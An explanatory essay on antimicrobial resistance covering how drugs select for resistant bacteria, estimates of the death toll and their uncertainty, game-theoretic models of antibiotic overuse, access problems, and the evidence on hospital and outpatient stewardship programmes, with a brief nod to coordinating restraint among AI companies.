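# The global response to antimicrobial resistance and what it suggests about coordinating restraint on AI

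## What is antimicrobial resistance, and how much harm does it do?

Antimicrobial resistance (AMR) is the evolved ability of bacteria, viruses, fungi or parasites to survive drugs that used to kill or stop them. Those drugs include antibiotics, which work only against bacteria, as well as antivirals, antifungals and antiparasitics. Most AMR policy and most estimates of AMR deaths concern antibiotics, because so much of medicine depends on them. Chemotherapy, organ transplants and joint replacements leave patients vulnerable to bacterial infection, and doctors offer them on the assumption that antibiotics will control it. When the usual drug fails, doctors turn to a second or third choice, which may be more toxic, and for a few infections no good choice is left.

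### How a drug selects for resistant bacteria

Resistance usually begins before the patient takes any medicine. Bacteria divide fast, and errors in copying their DNA occasionally alter the part of the cell that a drug attacks, or give the cell a better pump for expelling the drug. Suppose an infection holds a billion bacteria and one in a hundred million carries such a mutation. Ten cells can then survive the first dose. The drug kills the others, which had been competing with those ten for food and space, and the survivors multiply. The immune system often clears them, but if it doesn't, or if they reach another person first, the next infection starts out resistant. Biologists call this process selection. The drug changes which bacteria are left to reproduce, but no single bacterium adjusts to it.

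Selection also happens well away from the infection. An antibiotic taken for a chest infection also reaches the gut and skin, where it favours resistant strains among the harmless bacteria living there. A course of treatment can therefore add to resistance even when it cures the patient. Colds are caused by viruses, so taking an antibiotic for one adds to resistance without treating the illness. HealthDay's *CDC Names The 4 Most Dangerous Superbugs In The U.S* (2026), which reports on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), likewise describes each use as another chance for germs to adapt. Because the patient gets the benefit while everyone shares the harm, each user has a reason to take more than is good for all. Farms add to the selection pressure too, as regulators began licensing low doses of antibiotics in animal feed in the early 1950s.

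Resistance spreads faster than it would through new mutations alone because many resistance genes sit on plasmids, small loops of DNA separate from the bacterium's main chromosome. When two bacteria touch, a bridge can form between them, and one strand of the plasmid's DNA passes across. Each cell then builds the missing strand, so both end up with a complete plasmid. The two bacteria need not belong to the same species, so a gene from a harmless gut bacterium can end up in one that causes pneumonia. A plasmid can also carry genes against several drugs at once, so a single transfer can turn a treatable bacterium into one that resists most of the drugs a hospital has. Gut bacteria that resist carbapenems, antibiotics that doctors often save for when nothing else works, are among the germs that CDC ranks as urgent threats, and HealthDay singles them out for their ability to pass on resistance.

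### Why resistance can outlast the drug

Resistance often slows a bacterium's growth, an effect biologists call a fitness cost. Pumping out a drug takes energy, copying a plasmid takes resources, and a mutation that stops a drug from binding to the cell's machinery may also slow that machinery down. The slower growth hardly matters where the drug is present, because the drug kills susceptible competitors. Where the drug is absent, susceptible bacteria should outgrow resistant ones, which is the main biological reason to hope that using less of a drug will make resistance to it less common.

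How quickly that happens depends on how much resistance reduces the bacteria's reproduction. If resistant bacteria leave a fraction *s* fewer descendants per generation than susceptible ones, then after *t* generations the ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria is the starting ratio multiplied by (1 − *s*)^*t*. The ratio halves about every 69 generations if *s* is 1%, and about every 690 if *s* is 0.1%. If *s* is zero, the ratio does not fall.

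Further evolution tends to gradually reduce the disadvantage that resistance brings. Some resistance to streptomycin, an early tuberculosis drug, comes from a mutation that alters the ribosome, the structure that builds the cell's proteins, and makes it work more slowly. A second mutation elsewhere in the ribosome, called a compensating mutation, can restore much of the lost speed and leave the resistance intact. A cell that then loses only the resistance mutation can end up worse off, because the second mutation suits the altered ribosome and not the original.

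Plasmids are another obstacle, because one plasmid can carry genes for resisting both drug A and drug B. Every use of B then also favours bacteria that resist A, so a hospital that stops using A but keeps prescribing B may see no fall in resistance to A. This is called co-selection, and Britain had an apparent case in the 1990s. Doctors almost stopped prescribing sulphonamides, an old class of antibacterial drug, but at a London hospital resistance to them in the gut bacterium *E. coli* was at least as common at the end of the decade as at the start. Restraint is therefore more reliable for slowing the arrival of resistance than for reversing it, and limiting one drug may achieve little while related or linked drugs are still heavily used.

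### Fleming's warning

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance as early as December 1945, in his Nobel lecture. He worried about what would happen once anyone could buy the drug in a shop. He imagined a man with a sore throat who takes too little penicillin to kill his streptococci and passes the surviving bacteria to his wife. She develops pneumonia, and her doctor treats her with penicillin, but she dies because the bacteria are now resistant to it.

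Fleming was right that penicillin resistance would become a danger, but wrong about which bacteria would develop it and how. The streptococci behind most bacterial sore throats have stayed susceptible to penicillin. Resistance became a problem in staphylococci, common causes of wound infection, some of which make an enzyme that destroys the drug. By the late 1940s, only a few years after penicillin came into general use, the bacteriologist Mary Barber was finding that most of the staphylococcal infections she tested at a London hospital resisted it. Resistant strains spread from patient to patient on the wards after proper doses killed the susceptible ones, and this contributed more to the problem than underdosing did. Resistance to streptomycin appeared even faster. According to the review *Antimicrobial Resistance and Its Drivers*, doctors reported it in some tuberculosis patients within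 a year of the drug's approval in the United States.

### How many people it kills

The most thorough estimates come from the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance (GRAM) project. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset et al., 2024) estimates that bacterial AMR caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 (95% uncertainty interval 1.00 to 1.28 million) and was associated with 4.71 million deaths (4.23 to 5.19 million).

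Those figures differ because they use different comparisons. Deaths caused by AMR (the study's word is "attributable") are those that would have been avoided if the same infections had responded to the drugs, while associated deaths are those that would have been avoided if the infections had never happened. Suppose 100 people catch a resistant bloodstream infection and 30 die, and a susceptible strain would have killed 20 of them. Then all 30 deaths are associated with resistance and 10 are caused by it. A vaccine might have saved all 30 people, but a new antibiotic would have saved 10 at most. The smaller number is part of the larger, but *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns*, an agency report in The Straits Times from November 2026, treats them as separate when it says AMR causes over a million deaths and is linked to 4.7 million "others".

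Naghavi and colleagues had to estimate these deaths because death certificates rarely record whether a bacterium was resistant, and many countries lack the laboratories to find out. They did this by multiplying a series of estimates. They started with deaths from every cause and took the share that involved sepsis (organ failure caused by the body's response to infection). They divided those deaths by type of infection and then by bacterium, and applied the share of each bacterium that resists each drug. For deaths caused by AMR, they also multiplied by a term for the extra risk of dying when the infection is resistant. The data are better for some of these steps than for others.

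| What the model needs to know | Countries and territories with data, out of 204 |
|---|---|
| Deaths by underlying cause | 195 |
| Share of deaths involving sepsis, and the type of infection | 23 |
| Risk of death once infected | 104 |
| Which bacterium or other microbe is responsible | 142 |
| Share of each bacterium resistant to each drug | 161 |
| Extra risk of death from resistance | 154 |

Where a country has no resistance data, the model predicts a value from other information about the country, such as its estimated antibiotic consumption, and then smooths the result towards neighbouring places and adjacent years. Seven countries and territories had no data for any component. The sepsis step had the least data, with 23 countries used to represent the world. Naghavi and colleagues also had to assume that resistance raises the risk of death by the same proportion everywhere and at every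 age. This seems unlikely, because a hospital with ten alternative drugs has more ways to treat a resistant infection than a clinic with one.

The published interval of 1.00 to 1.28 million probably makes the estimate look more precise than it is, because it includes the statistical uncertainty at each step but little of the uncertainty about whether such assumptions hold. The project has already revised its estimate for 2019. Its first study, *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (2022), estimated that AMR caused 1.27 million deaths that year, and *Recent approaches in computational modelling for controlling pathogen threats* gives the interval as 0.91 to 1.71 million. The 2024 study lowered the estimate to 1.20 million. The order of magnitude looks solid. Both studies count only bacterial infections, so they leave out fungi such as *Candida auris*. US cases of *C.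 auris* rose from 48 in 2016 to 6,304 in 2024, according to HealthDay.

### A death toll that hides the trend

Annual deaths caused by AMR rose only slightly between 1990 and 2021, from 1.06 million to 1.14 million, and the rate per 100,000 people fell from 19.8 to 14.5. Resistance still got worse, but better care and prevention lowered the death rate from sepsis. Naghavi and colleagues broke down the change in annual deaths associated with AMR between 1990 and 2019. Population growth added 1.74 million deaths, population ageing added 792,000, and greater resistance added 675,000. The lower death rate from sepsis reduced the total by 3.09 million, and the net increase was only 163,000.

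Deaths caused by AMR among children under five fell from 488,000 in 1990 to 193,000 in 2021, as vaccines, clean water and sanitation spread. Over the same period, deaths among people over 70 rose by more than 80%. In 2021, the death rate from AMR was highest in sub-Saharan Africa, at 18.5 per 100,000 people, compared with 11.4 in high-income countries. Many people in poorer countries still die because they cannot get a suitable antibiotic, so policy cannot aim only to reduce use.

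The death toll is therefore a poor measure of whether efforts to restrain antibiotic use are working. Deaths can rise because a country's population is ageing, or fall because it built sewers, regardless of whether it cut its prescribing.

### How far to trust the forecasts

Naghavi and colleagues forecast 39.1 million deaths caused by AMR between 2025 and 2050 (33.0 to 46.0 million), rising to 1.91 million a year by 2050. They projected past trends in AMR's share of deaths and applied them to separate forecasts of how many people will die, at what age and of what cause. Most of the rise comes from a larger and older population. The death rate climbs from 14.2 per 100,000 people in 2022 to 20.4 in 2050, but after adjustment for age it falls to 12.4.

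The model also doesn't allow for a new resistant pathogen, and it projects resistance as a whole instead of bacterium by bacterium. The actual toll could be well above the interval if there is a bad outbreak, or well below it if care improves. In one alternative scenario, regular new drugs against Gram-negative bacteria (a group that includes *E. coli* and many of the hardest infections to treat) avert 11.1 million AMR deaths by 2050. In another, better treatment of infections and wider access to antibiotics avert 92 million deaths, though many of those deaths have nothing to do with resistance.

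An older, higher estimate of 10 million deaths a year by 2050 still circulates. It comes from a 2014 review that the economist Jim O'Neill led for the British government. de Kraker, Stewardson and Harbarth (2016), in *Will 10 Million People Die a Year due to Antimicrobial Resistance*, traced it to a scenario in which resistance rises by 40 percentage points and infections double, with no data to support either assumption. The model applied infection rates from mostly large European hospitals to whole countries, then to the rest of the world. It extrapolated from bloodstream infections to other kinds using ratios from two small studies, one of which had four relevant cases. It gave no confidence interval. Naghavi and colleagues compared the 10 million with their own forecast of 8.22 million associated deaths in 2050, while cautioning that the two studies cover different diseases. But the older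 model multiplied infections by the deaths attributable to them, so the fairer comparison is arguably with the newer forecast of 1.91 million attributable deaths, about a fifth of the older figure.

### What the laboratories report

Surveillance measures resistance more directly. PAHO's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025), a release from the Americas office of the World Health Organization (WHO), reports that one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 were resistant to antibiotic treatment. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in over 40% of the combinations of bacterium and drug that WHO tracks, typically by 5% to 15% a year.

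"One in six" is the share of laboratory-tested samples that were resistant, not the rate of resistant infection in the population, as *Current State of the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* points out. De Kraker and colleagues explain that where doctors send samples only from the sickest patients, or from those whose first drug has failed, resistant strains are overrepresented and the share comes out too high. This is most likely in poor countries, where resistant infections also most often go undetected. WHO's figure covers eight common pathogens, and *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* notes that 48% of countries did not report in 2023, while about half of those that did lacked the systems to produce reliable data. These limits also apply to the regional figures (one in three in South-East Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean, one in five in Africa). The Straits Times reports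 that WHO's 2026 survey found only 36% of countries had a national reference laboratory able to test for resistance in every bacterium and fungus WHO monitors.

Estimates of the harm are uncertain even in a rich country with good laboratories. CDC's *Antimicrobial Resistance Threats Reports* put the American toll at 9.7 million infections and 50,800 deaths a year in the 2026 edition and nearly 44,000 deaths in the 2019 edition, but CDC changed its methods in between and warns against comparing the totals. The 2026 death total also includes 11,339 deaths from *C. difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotic use can set off but that is not typically resistant, as Discover Magazine's *New CDC Report Puts Drug-Resistant Infections at 9.7 Million and 50,800 Deaths* explains. CDC's range for that figure is 0 to 25,283.

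## Why does restraint in antibiotic use require collective action?

Each use of an antibiotic adds to resistance, which mostly harms people who had no part in the decision. Economists call this a negative externality. The drug's price doesn't include that harm, so people buy more than they would if they had to pay for it. A farmer who gives up antibiotics, on the other hand, bears the full cost but shares the benefit with everyone, including farmers who don't cut back. Those farmers are free riding, which means benefiting from someone else's effort without contributing to it.

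### What antibiotic users share

Antibiotics are private goods, as *From discovery to preparedness* points out, but their users share the drugs' effectiveness. Effectiveness resembles a common-pool resource, which is hard to keep people from using and shrinks as they use it. The standard example is the pasture in Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay on the "tragedy of the commons". Each herdsman keeps all the profit from one more cow but shares the damage to the grass with the others, so they all keep adding cows until the grass gives out. One of Hardin's remedies was to divide the resource among private owners, who would then bear the damage from their own overuse. *Do We Need to Put Society First?* (Foster and Grundmann, 2006) explains that this can't work for antibiotics, because nobody can separate one doctor's share of a drug's effectiveness from another's.

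A public good, such as street lighting, is open to everyone, and one person's use leaves no less for others. *The Global Challenge of Antimicrobial Resistance* classifies antibiotic effectiveness as a public good. Weldon, Liddell and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing antimicrobial resistance as a series of collective action problems*, reject that label because using antibiotics depletes their effectiveness. The label affects policy because the main problem with a public good is who will supply it, while people sharing a common pool, which shrinks with use, also have to decide how much each of them may use.

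The comparison with a pasture is only partly right. When people use less of a drug, some of the resistance to it recedes, much as grass grows back. But researchers can also find new drugs. *The Economics of Antibiotic Resistance* (McDonnell, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2024) reports wide agreement that resistance is depleting the stock of effective antibiotics faster than discovery replenishes it. Using an antibiotic can also help other people by curing an infection before the patient passes it on, whereas an extra cow never improves the neighbours' grazing. Many people cannot get antibiotics at all, which is why Weldon and colleagues say that effectiveness is not yet a *global* common-pool resource.

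### A hundred farms

A hypothetical example shows why a shared interest in restraint does not produce restraint. Each of 100 farms can gain $10,000 a year by routinely giving its animals antibiotics. Each farm's use also causes $20,000 of harm through resistance, spread equally across all 100 farms. Every farm therefore loses $200 for each farm that uses the drugs, including itself.

| Farms using antibiotics | Result for each user | Result for each abstainer | Result for all 100 together |
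|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | +$9,800 | −$200 | −$10,000 |
| 40 | +$2,000 | −$8,000 | −$400,000 |
| 100 | −$10,000 | – | −$1,000,000 |

A farm that starts using antibiotics gains $10,000 and adds $200 to its own losses, so it is $9,800 better off no matter how many others use them. Every farm therefore has a reason to start, but if they all do, each ends up $10,000 worse off than if none had. If 60 farms abstain and 40 use antibiotics, each abstaining farm loses $8,000 and each user gains $2,000.

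An agreement can be worth making even if not everyone joins. If all 100 farms use antibiotics and some of them stop together, each one that stops gives up $10,000 but avoids $200 of harm for every farm in the group, so the members come out ahead if there are at least 51 of them. If 60 farms stop, for instance, each loses $8,000 instead of the $10,000 it would lose if every farm used the drugs. But any one of the 60 would do better still by going back to antibiotics while the other 59 abstained. A national government can prevent this with a ban, or with a fine of more than $9,800. Countries have no government above them, so agreements between them must be self-enforcing, meaning that each country must find it worthwhile to stay in, as the economist Scott Barrett argues in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006).

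The temptation to use antibiotics depends on how much of the harm falls on the user. A farm would stop without any agreement if its own share of the harm exceeded what it gained. No single farm or doctor bears close to that much, but a whole country might. Researchers disagree about whether a country benefits from acting alone. Weldon, Liddell and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Pandemic Instrument Can Start Turning Collective Problems into Collective Solutions* that cutting overuse in one country may make little difference overall unless many others do it too. Foster and Grundmann think a country can benefit even if its neighbours do less, because resistance varies from region to region with antibiotic use. If they are right, free riding is a bigger obstacle to restraint by individual farmers and doctors than to restraint by governments, which can take into account all the harm inside their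 borders.

So far the example has held the $10,000 gain fixed, but it would shrink as bacteria become resistant. Suppose it falls by a fifth each year, while each farm's use still causes $20,000 of harm a year. A farm will keep using the drugs until its gain drops below the $200 its own use costs it, which happens in the nineteenth year. By then each farm has gained about $49,000 and suffered $360,000 of harm. Stopping at that point costs a farm nothing and needs no agreement, but the drug has lost nearly all its value to farmers and perhaps much of its value to hospitals.

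Agreements also get easier to reach as the drug becomes less effective. Once the gain has fallen to $5,000, 26 farms are enough to benefit from stopping together, down from 51 at first. A ban that meets little opposition from users may therefore have come only after they had got most of the drug's benefit.

### Doctors and prescriptions

Doctors face a similar choice, with their patients' health at stake instead of money. Colman, Krockow and colleagues (2019), in *Medical prescribing and antibiotic resistance*, modelled doctors who see patients with symptoms of a bacterial infection, cannot yet confirm it, and care only about their own patients. The probability that a patient has a bacterial infection is φ, and *q* is the share of such patients across the whole population who get antibiotics. The drug's effectiveness falls linearly with *q*, from preventing all serious illness from infection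 when almost nobody takes it to preventing none when everyone does. If the risk of serious illness in an infected, untreated patient is set to 1, a doctor's expected payoff is −φ for withholding the drug and −φ*q* for prescribing it.

A treated patient's payoff, −φ*q*, is better than an untreated patient's, −φ, whenever *q* is below 1, so prescribing is the better choice for the individual patient whatever other doctors do. But if every doctor always prescribes, *q* reaches 1 and patients do no better than if antibiotics did not exist. If all doctors treat the same share of their patients, the average payoff is −φ(1 − *q* + *q*²), which is best when they treat half. There is then a quarter less serious illness than if they treat everyone or no one.

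Colman and colleagues also worked out what happens over time if doctors drift towards whichever choice has been giving better results. The share of patients who get antibiotics, *q*, then changes at the rate φ*q*(1 − *q*)². This rate is positive for every *q* between 0 and 1, so prescribing keeps rising from any starting point. It rises fastest when a third of patients are getting the drugs, then slows because the advantage of prescribing shrinks as the drugs fail.

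The model shows how good doctors can produce a bad result, but treating half of patients is not a sensible target. That figure depends on assuming that antibiotics fail completely if everyone takes them. If they still prevented at least half of serious illness when everyone took them, the best policy in the model would be to treat everyone, and there would be no tragedy of the commons. Colman and colleagues acknowledge that possibility, but they leave out side effects, which give a doctor some reason not to prescribe for a likely cold, and they assume that no doctor gives much weight to resistance in the wider population.

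Foster and Grundmann's argument also depends on how quickly effectiveness falls as use rises. They multiply the benefit patients get from a given level of antibiotic use by the effectiveness that remains at that level. Better tests, and campaigns against prescribing for colds, can bring use down to the level that is best for each patient. If antibiotics remain effective enough at that level, cutting waste is enough. If they don't, the best level for society is lower, and some patients whom an antibiotic would help will have to go without. Foster and Grundmann had no data to show which case applies, and Colman and colleagues only assume that effectiveness falls in a straight line as use rises.

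Neither model accounts for the transmission that antibiotics prevent. *When Does Overuse of Antibiotics Become a Tragedy of the Commons?* (Porco, Gao and colleagues, 2012) presents two models that do. In the simpler one, people are uninfected, infected with a susceptible strain or infected with a resistant one, and treatment sometimes turns a susceptible infection into a resistant one. The resistant strain spreads no more easily than the susceptible one, and often less easily, because resistance reduces its fitness. Treating someone therefore adds to resistance but also removes a source of infection. Under some conditions, more treatment helps society even though resistance grows, while under others it harms society. When it also harms the patient, self-interest already favours restraint. Porco and colleagues recommend judging each disease separately.

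Infectious-disease specialists are more confident than mathematical models warrant that overprescribing antibiotics could lead to a tragedy of the commons. Colman and colleagues cite a survey in which 96% of 1,530 American professionals in the field held this view. The survey paper, *Antibiotic Use as a Tragedy of the Commons*, notes that models have rarely provided evidence for it or specified when it would be true.

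If doctors and society do want different things, changing what doctors know may help. Laboratory results usually take days, so doctors often start treatment on a guess. *A game theoretic approach reveals that discretizing clinical information can reduce antibiotic misuse* proposes giving doctors coarser information while they wait. Suppose a doctor prescribes whenever the chance of a bacterial infection is above 20%, but society would be better off with a threshold of 40%. If a computer system reports a 30% chance, the doctor will prescribe. If it labels everyone below 40% as "low risk", and patients in that group have an average risk of 15%, the doctor will hold off, even though the doctor's motives haven't changed. The drawback is that patients in the group whose own risk is 35% go without a drug that their doctor would have given them had the system reported the exact figure.

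### Use, containment and discovery

Countries need more from one another than lower antibiotic use. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* sorts global public goods by how countries' efforts combine. Some depend on the total effort of all countries, some on the country that does least (the weakest link), and some on the single best effort. If three countries make efforts of 8, 5 and 1, the result is 14 for a total-effort good, 1 for a weakest-link good and 8 for a single-best-effort good. An extra unit of effort from the weakest country would raise the total by one, just as an extra unit from the strongest would. It would also raise the weakest-link result by one, but it wouldn't change the single-best-effort result.

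Restraint in antibiotic use fits the total-effort type best. Each unnecessary course avoided helps a little, and no country can do enough alone. The biggest users matter most, so an agreement can do without some of the smaller ones. Barrett has a separate chapter on mutual restraint, where states agree on what not to do, and antibiotic use belongs there too.

Containing resistant bacteria is closer to a weakest-link problem, because a strain that spreads unnoticed in one country can travel to the rest. Weldon and colleagues (2024) put infection prevention and surveillance in this group, and argue that past a certain point a rich country protects itself better by paying for clinics and laboratories abroad than by adding more at home. Still, a well-run hospital system can do much better than the weakest one. Foster and Grundmann describe hospitals that contained outbreaks by searching for resistant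 bacteria and isolating the patients who carried them. This approach is expensive, however, and can't stop resistance from spreading outside hospitals.

Drug discovery is a single-best-effort problem, since one company or government could pay for a new antibiotic that helps patients everywhere. But each may wait for another to pay. Weldon and colleagues call this a volunteer's dilemma and illustrate it with a good that is worth 5 to each person and costs a volunteer 1 to provide. A volunteer always ends up with 4, while someone who waits gets 5 if another person volunteers and nothing if nobody does. With two players who cannot coordinate, in equilibrium each volunteers 80% of the time, which leaves a 4% chance that nobody does. With ten players, each volunteers only about 16% of the time, and the chance that nobody does rises to 17%. Having more countries that could pay for a new antibiotic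 can therefore make it less likely that any of them will.

A new drug does not solve the problems of access and overuse. Weldon and colleagues point to COVID-19, when a few governments and companies paid for vaccines and rich countries then took most of the doses. Even if a new antibiotic did reach everyone, people would be under the same pressure to overuse it as they are with the old ones.

Weldon and colleagues count nine collective-action problems in AMR, some of them easier to solve than the farms' problem. Agreeing on common methods for surveillance can be a "stag hunt", in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both hold their positions, though either could leave to catch a hare. In the paper's version, each hunter gets 5 if both stay, and one who leaves gets 2. A hunter who trusts the other to stay has no reason to leave, so reassurance is enough. In the paper's version of the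 commons dilemma, two players who both hold back get 3 each, but one who cheats while the other holds back gets 5. Trust alone won't solve that, so someone has to change the payoffs. The same distinction applies to AI companies deciding whether to slow down together.

### People who need more antibiotics

The most serious objection to treating resistance as a problem of overuse is that many people die because they get no antibiotic at all. Weldon and colleagues cite an estimate that 5.7 million people a year die of infections that existing drugs could potentially treat, compared with 1.27 million deaths caused by resistance in 2019. *Social science contributions to the global action plan on antimicrobial resistance* attributes all 5.7 million deaths to poor access. This goes too far because some of those patients would have died even with treatment. The two figures also come from studies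 that used different methods, so their ratio is unreliable. But even if the estimate of deaths from poor access were three times too high, the true number would still exceed the estimate of deaths from resistance. Ramanan Laxminarayan, president of the research organisation One Health Trust, draws the same conclusion in Eurasia Review's *Protect The Medicines That Protect Us* (2024).

Poor access to antibiotics also adds to resistance. Untreated infections spread, and people who can't afford a full course may share one or buy substandard drugs that leave some of the bacteria alive. When drugs such as penicillin are in short supply, doctors may switch to broader-spectrum drugs, which kill more kinds of bacteria and are more likely to generate resistance, according to McDonnell and colleagues.

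Simply cutting total use is therefore the wrong goal. Suppose a clinic joins the 100 farms, and its antibiotics do $100,000 of good for its patients and the same $20,000 of harm through resistance. Stopping a farm's use produces a net gain of $10,000, while stopping the clinic's produces a net loss of $80,000. A policy that stopped use at the clinic and eight farms would have no net benefit.

Raising the price could make that mistake. *Antibiotic resistance as a tragedy of the commons* argues for a tax on antibiotic use in humans, so that users pay for some of the harm they cause. But McDonnell and colleagues point out that willingness to pay is a poor guide to who needs the drug. Someone with a cold in a rich country can easily pay the tax, while a family whose child has pneumonia may not be able to. A tax would have to exempt essential treatment or return the money to people who cannot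 afford treatment.

McDonnell and colleagues recommend raising use where it is lowest and unmet need is greatest, while cutting unnecessary use elsewhere. Unnecessary use seems common. Weldon and colleagues cite a finding that about 43% of antimicrobial prescriptions at American outpatient visits in 2015 were inappropriate or lacked a documented reason, although a missing note does not prove that the patient didn't need the drug. Vaccines, clean water and better hospital hygiene serve both goals, since someone who never gets infected needs no antibiotic. In their 2022 paper, Weldon and colleagues propose dividing the work unequally, an idea they take from climate agreements. Rich countries would restrain their use more and pay for most of the new drugs, while poorer countries would get better access.

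Targets can combine restraint with access. According to Eurasia Review, a series in *The Lancet* proposed reducing deaths from AMR by 10%, inappropriate use in people by 20% and inappropriate use in animals by 30%, all by 2030. The target for people assumes that everyone can get the basic antibiotics in WHO's "Access" group. Because the targets for use cover only inappropriate use, a country could meet them even if its total use rose. But inappropriate use is hardest to identify in clinics without a laboratory, where patients are often also the least likely to get the antibiotics they need.

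## Do stewardship programmes reduce antibiotic use and resistance?

Antimicrobial stewardship is the organised effort to give patients antimicrobials only when they need them, and to use the right drug, dose and length of treatment. Most programmes give doctors better information, make some drugs harder to order, or show doctors how their prescribing compares with their colleagues', without changing what doctors gain or lose by prescribing. Trials leave little doubt that these programmes reduce antibiotic use, but the evidence that they reduce resistance is much weaker.

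### Inside a hospital programme

A hospital stewardship programme usually has a small team, often led by an infection specialist and a pharmacist. The team writes a policy on which drug to try first for each common infection and how long to continue it, then tries to get other doctors to follow the policy.

One method is prior approval, where the pharmacy won't release certain drugs until someone on the team agrees. A surgeon who wants a carbapenem, for example, has to ring up and explain why. This can stop an unnecessary course before it starts. But the team has to decide before anyone knows much about the infection, and a very sick patient may wait longer for a first dose.

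Many hospitals instead let the doctor start treatment at once and review it after two or three days. By then the laboratory has usually grown the bacterium and tested which drugs kill it, and the doctor can see whether the patient has improved. The doctor can stop the antibiotic, switch to a narrower one, replace a drip with tablets or set an end date. Busy wards tend to let a treatment run on, so someone has to prompt the review. Matuluko, Macdonald and colleagues (2020), in *Interventions to improve the review of antibiotic therapy in acute care hospitals*, found 14 studies of ways to do this. Thirteen tested several strategies at once, so it is hard to tell which ones worked.

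Teams also audit prescriptions and show doctors how often they followed the policy. Rapid diagnostics shorten the time doctors spend guessing which drug will work. Once a bacterium has grown, a machine can identify its species within minutes, and genetic tests can detect some resistance genes within hours. A faster result reduces antibiotic use only if somebody reads it and changes the treatment.

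### Less use, with no more deaths

Cochrane's *Improving how physicians working in hospital settings prescribe antibiotics* summarises the largest review of hospital programmes, by Davey and colleagues (2017). The review covers 221 studies, 58 of them randomised trials. In 29 trials with 23,394 patients, the share of patients treated in line with hospital policy rose from 43% to 58%. In 14 trials, the average course of antibiotics fell by 1.95 days, from 11.0 days.

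Stewardship did not obviously harm patients. In 28 trials with 15,827 patients, 11% died in each group, and the confidence interval runs from one percentage point fewer deaths with stewardship to no difference. Hospital stays were probably about a day shorter with stewardship. Most of the randomised trials had a high risk of bias, but the main results were similar when the reviewers included only the better trials. The reviewers concluded that further trials comparing stewardship with no intervention would be unlikely to change the answer.

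Davey and colleagues also compared restriction, meaning rules such as prior approval, with enablement, meaning advice and feedback. Both improved prescribing, and rules worked better when combined with advice. Seven studies raised concerns that rules delayed treatment or damaged trust between infection specialists and ward doctors, though the evidence is weak. Feedback made advice more effective, but only 4 of the 23 randomised trials of enablement used it. Hospitals could therefore probably do better than these averages, under which 42% of patients still received treatment outside the policy.

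Later studies also find lower use. *Antibiotic prescribing patterns and consumption at a comprehensive specialized hospital* (2026), a study from northern Ethiopia, cites a meta-analysis in which antibiotic use was about 28% lower in hospitals and clinics with stewardship programmes.

### Letters to family doctors

Community and outpatient care accounts for 90% of antibiotic use, according to Origo's *Veszélyes baktériumok terjednek Európában* (2026), which covers a release from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC). A general practitioner (GP) can't watch a patient for three days before deciding whether to continue a drug. Some GPs use a delayed prescription, which the patient collects only if the illness gets worse or doesn't clear up. Others use a finger-prick test for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation that tends to rise more in serious bacterial infections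 than in colds.

Health authorities can also tell doctors that they prescribe more antibiotics than nearby practices. *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics* (Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues, 2016) tested this in 1,581 English practices whose prescribing was in the top fifth for their area. The trial left out 79 practices with exceptionally high rates, which might have reflected errors or unusual patients. In September 2014, England's Chief Medical Officer wrote to every GP in a randomly chosen half of the practices. The letter said that their practice prescribed more antibiotics than 80% of those nearby and suggested three responses, including offering delayed prescriptions.

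Over the next six months, those practices dispensed 126.98 antibiotic items per 1,000 patients, compared with 131.25 in the control practices, after adjustment for age, sex and past prescribing. The 3.3% reduction amounted to about 73,000 fewer items and cost £4,335 in printing and postage. The difference showed no sign of fading before the control practices received the letter too. But the trial included only heavy prescribers, so the same policy would have cut England's total by 0.85%.

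Hallsworth and colleagues also randomly assigned practices to receive posters and leaflets for patients. These had no significant effect on prescribing over the whole period, though it was slightly higher in the month they arrived. Telling the public about resistance may work less well than telling doctors about their own prescribing.

The letters mainly reduced prescriptions of penicillins and macrolides, which doctors often prescribe for coughs and sore throats. That suggests many of the prescriptions they prevented were unnecessary, but penicillins also treat pneumonia, and Hallsworth and colleagues didn't measure patients' health or antibiotic resistance.

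### Does resistance fall too?

Baur, Gladstone and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of antibiotic stewardship on the incidence of infection and colonisation*, pooled 32 hospital studies covering about nine million patient-days. They compared how often patients carried or were ill with resistant bacteria before and after each programme began. Multidrug-resistant Gram-negative bacteria became 51% less common. MRSA, a staphylococcus that resists most penicillins and related drugs, fell by 37%, and *C. difficile* infections fell by 32%. Vancomycin-resistant enterococci, which also cause hospital infections, did not decline.

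More than half of the studies compared one period with another, without a control group. This design can make an ineffective programme look effective, because hospitals often start one after a bad year. Suppose a hospital normally has 20 resistant infections a year but by chance has 30. It launches a programme, and the next year's count falls to 20, as it probably would have done anyway. In a before–after study, stewardship would appear to have cut infections by a third.

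Baur and colleagues found very different results for different study designs. A ratio below 1 means resistant bacteria became less common after the programme began.

| Study design | Studies | Ratio, after to before | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before–after | 18 | 0.66 | 0.54 to 0.81 |
| Cohort | 7 | 0.79 | 0.61 to 1.02 |
| Interrupted time series | 6 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.50 |

An interrupted time series takes many measurements before and after a change, so researchers can check whether the later results depart from the earlier trend. It is usually the strongest of the three designs, and the studies that used it show no fall here. This doesn't prove that stewardship failed, because Baur and colleagues reduced each study to a single before-and-after ratio, which discards the trend. If resistance would have risen by 40% without a programme and rose by 20% with one, the ratio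 would still be 1.20. But the large reductions in the headline figures depend heavily on the weaker studies.

Resistance fell by 66% in hospitals that improved hand hygiene at the same time as stewardship, and by 17% in those that didn't. At one French hospital in the analysis, the rate of MRSA fell by 84%, from 123 cases in 113,194 patient-days before its programme to 26 in 153,283 afterwards. The hospital had also improved hand hygiene and begun isolating patients, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from using fewer antibiotics.

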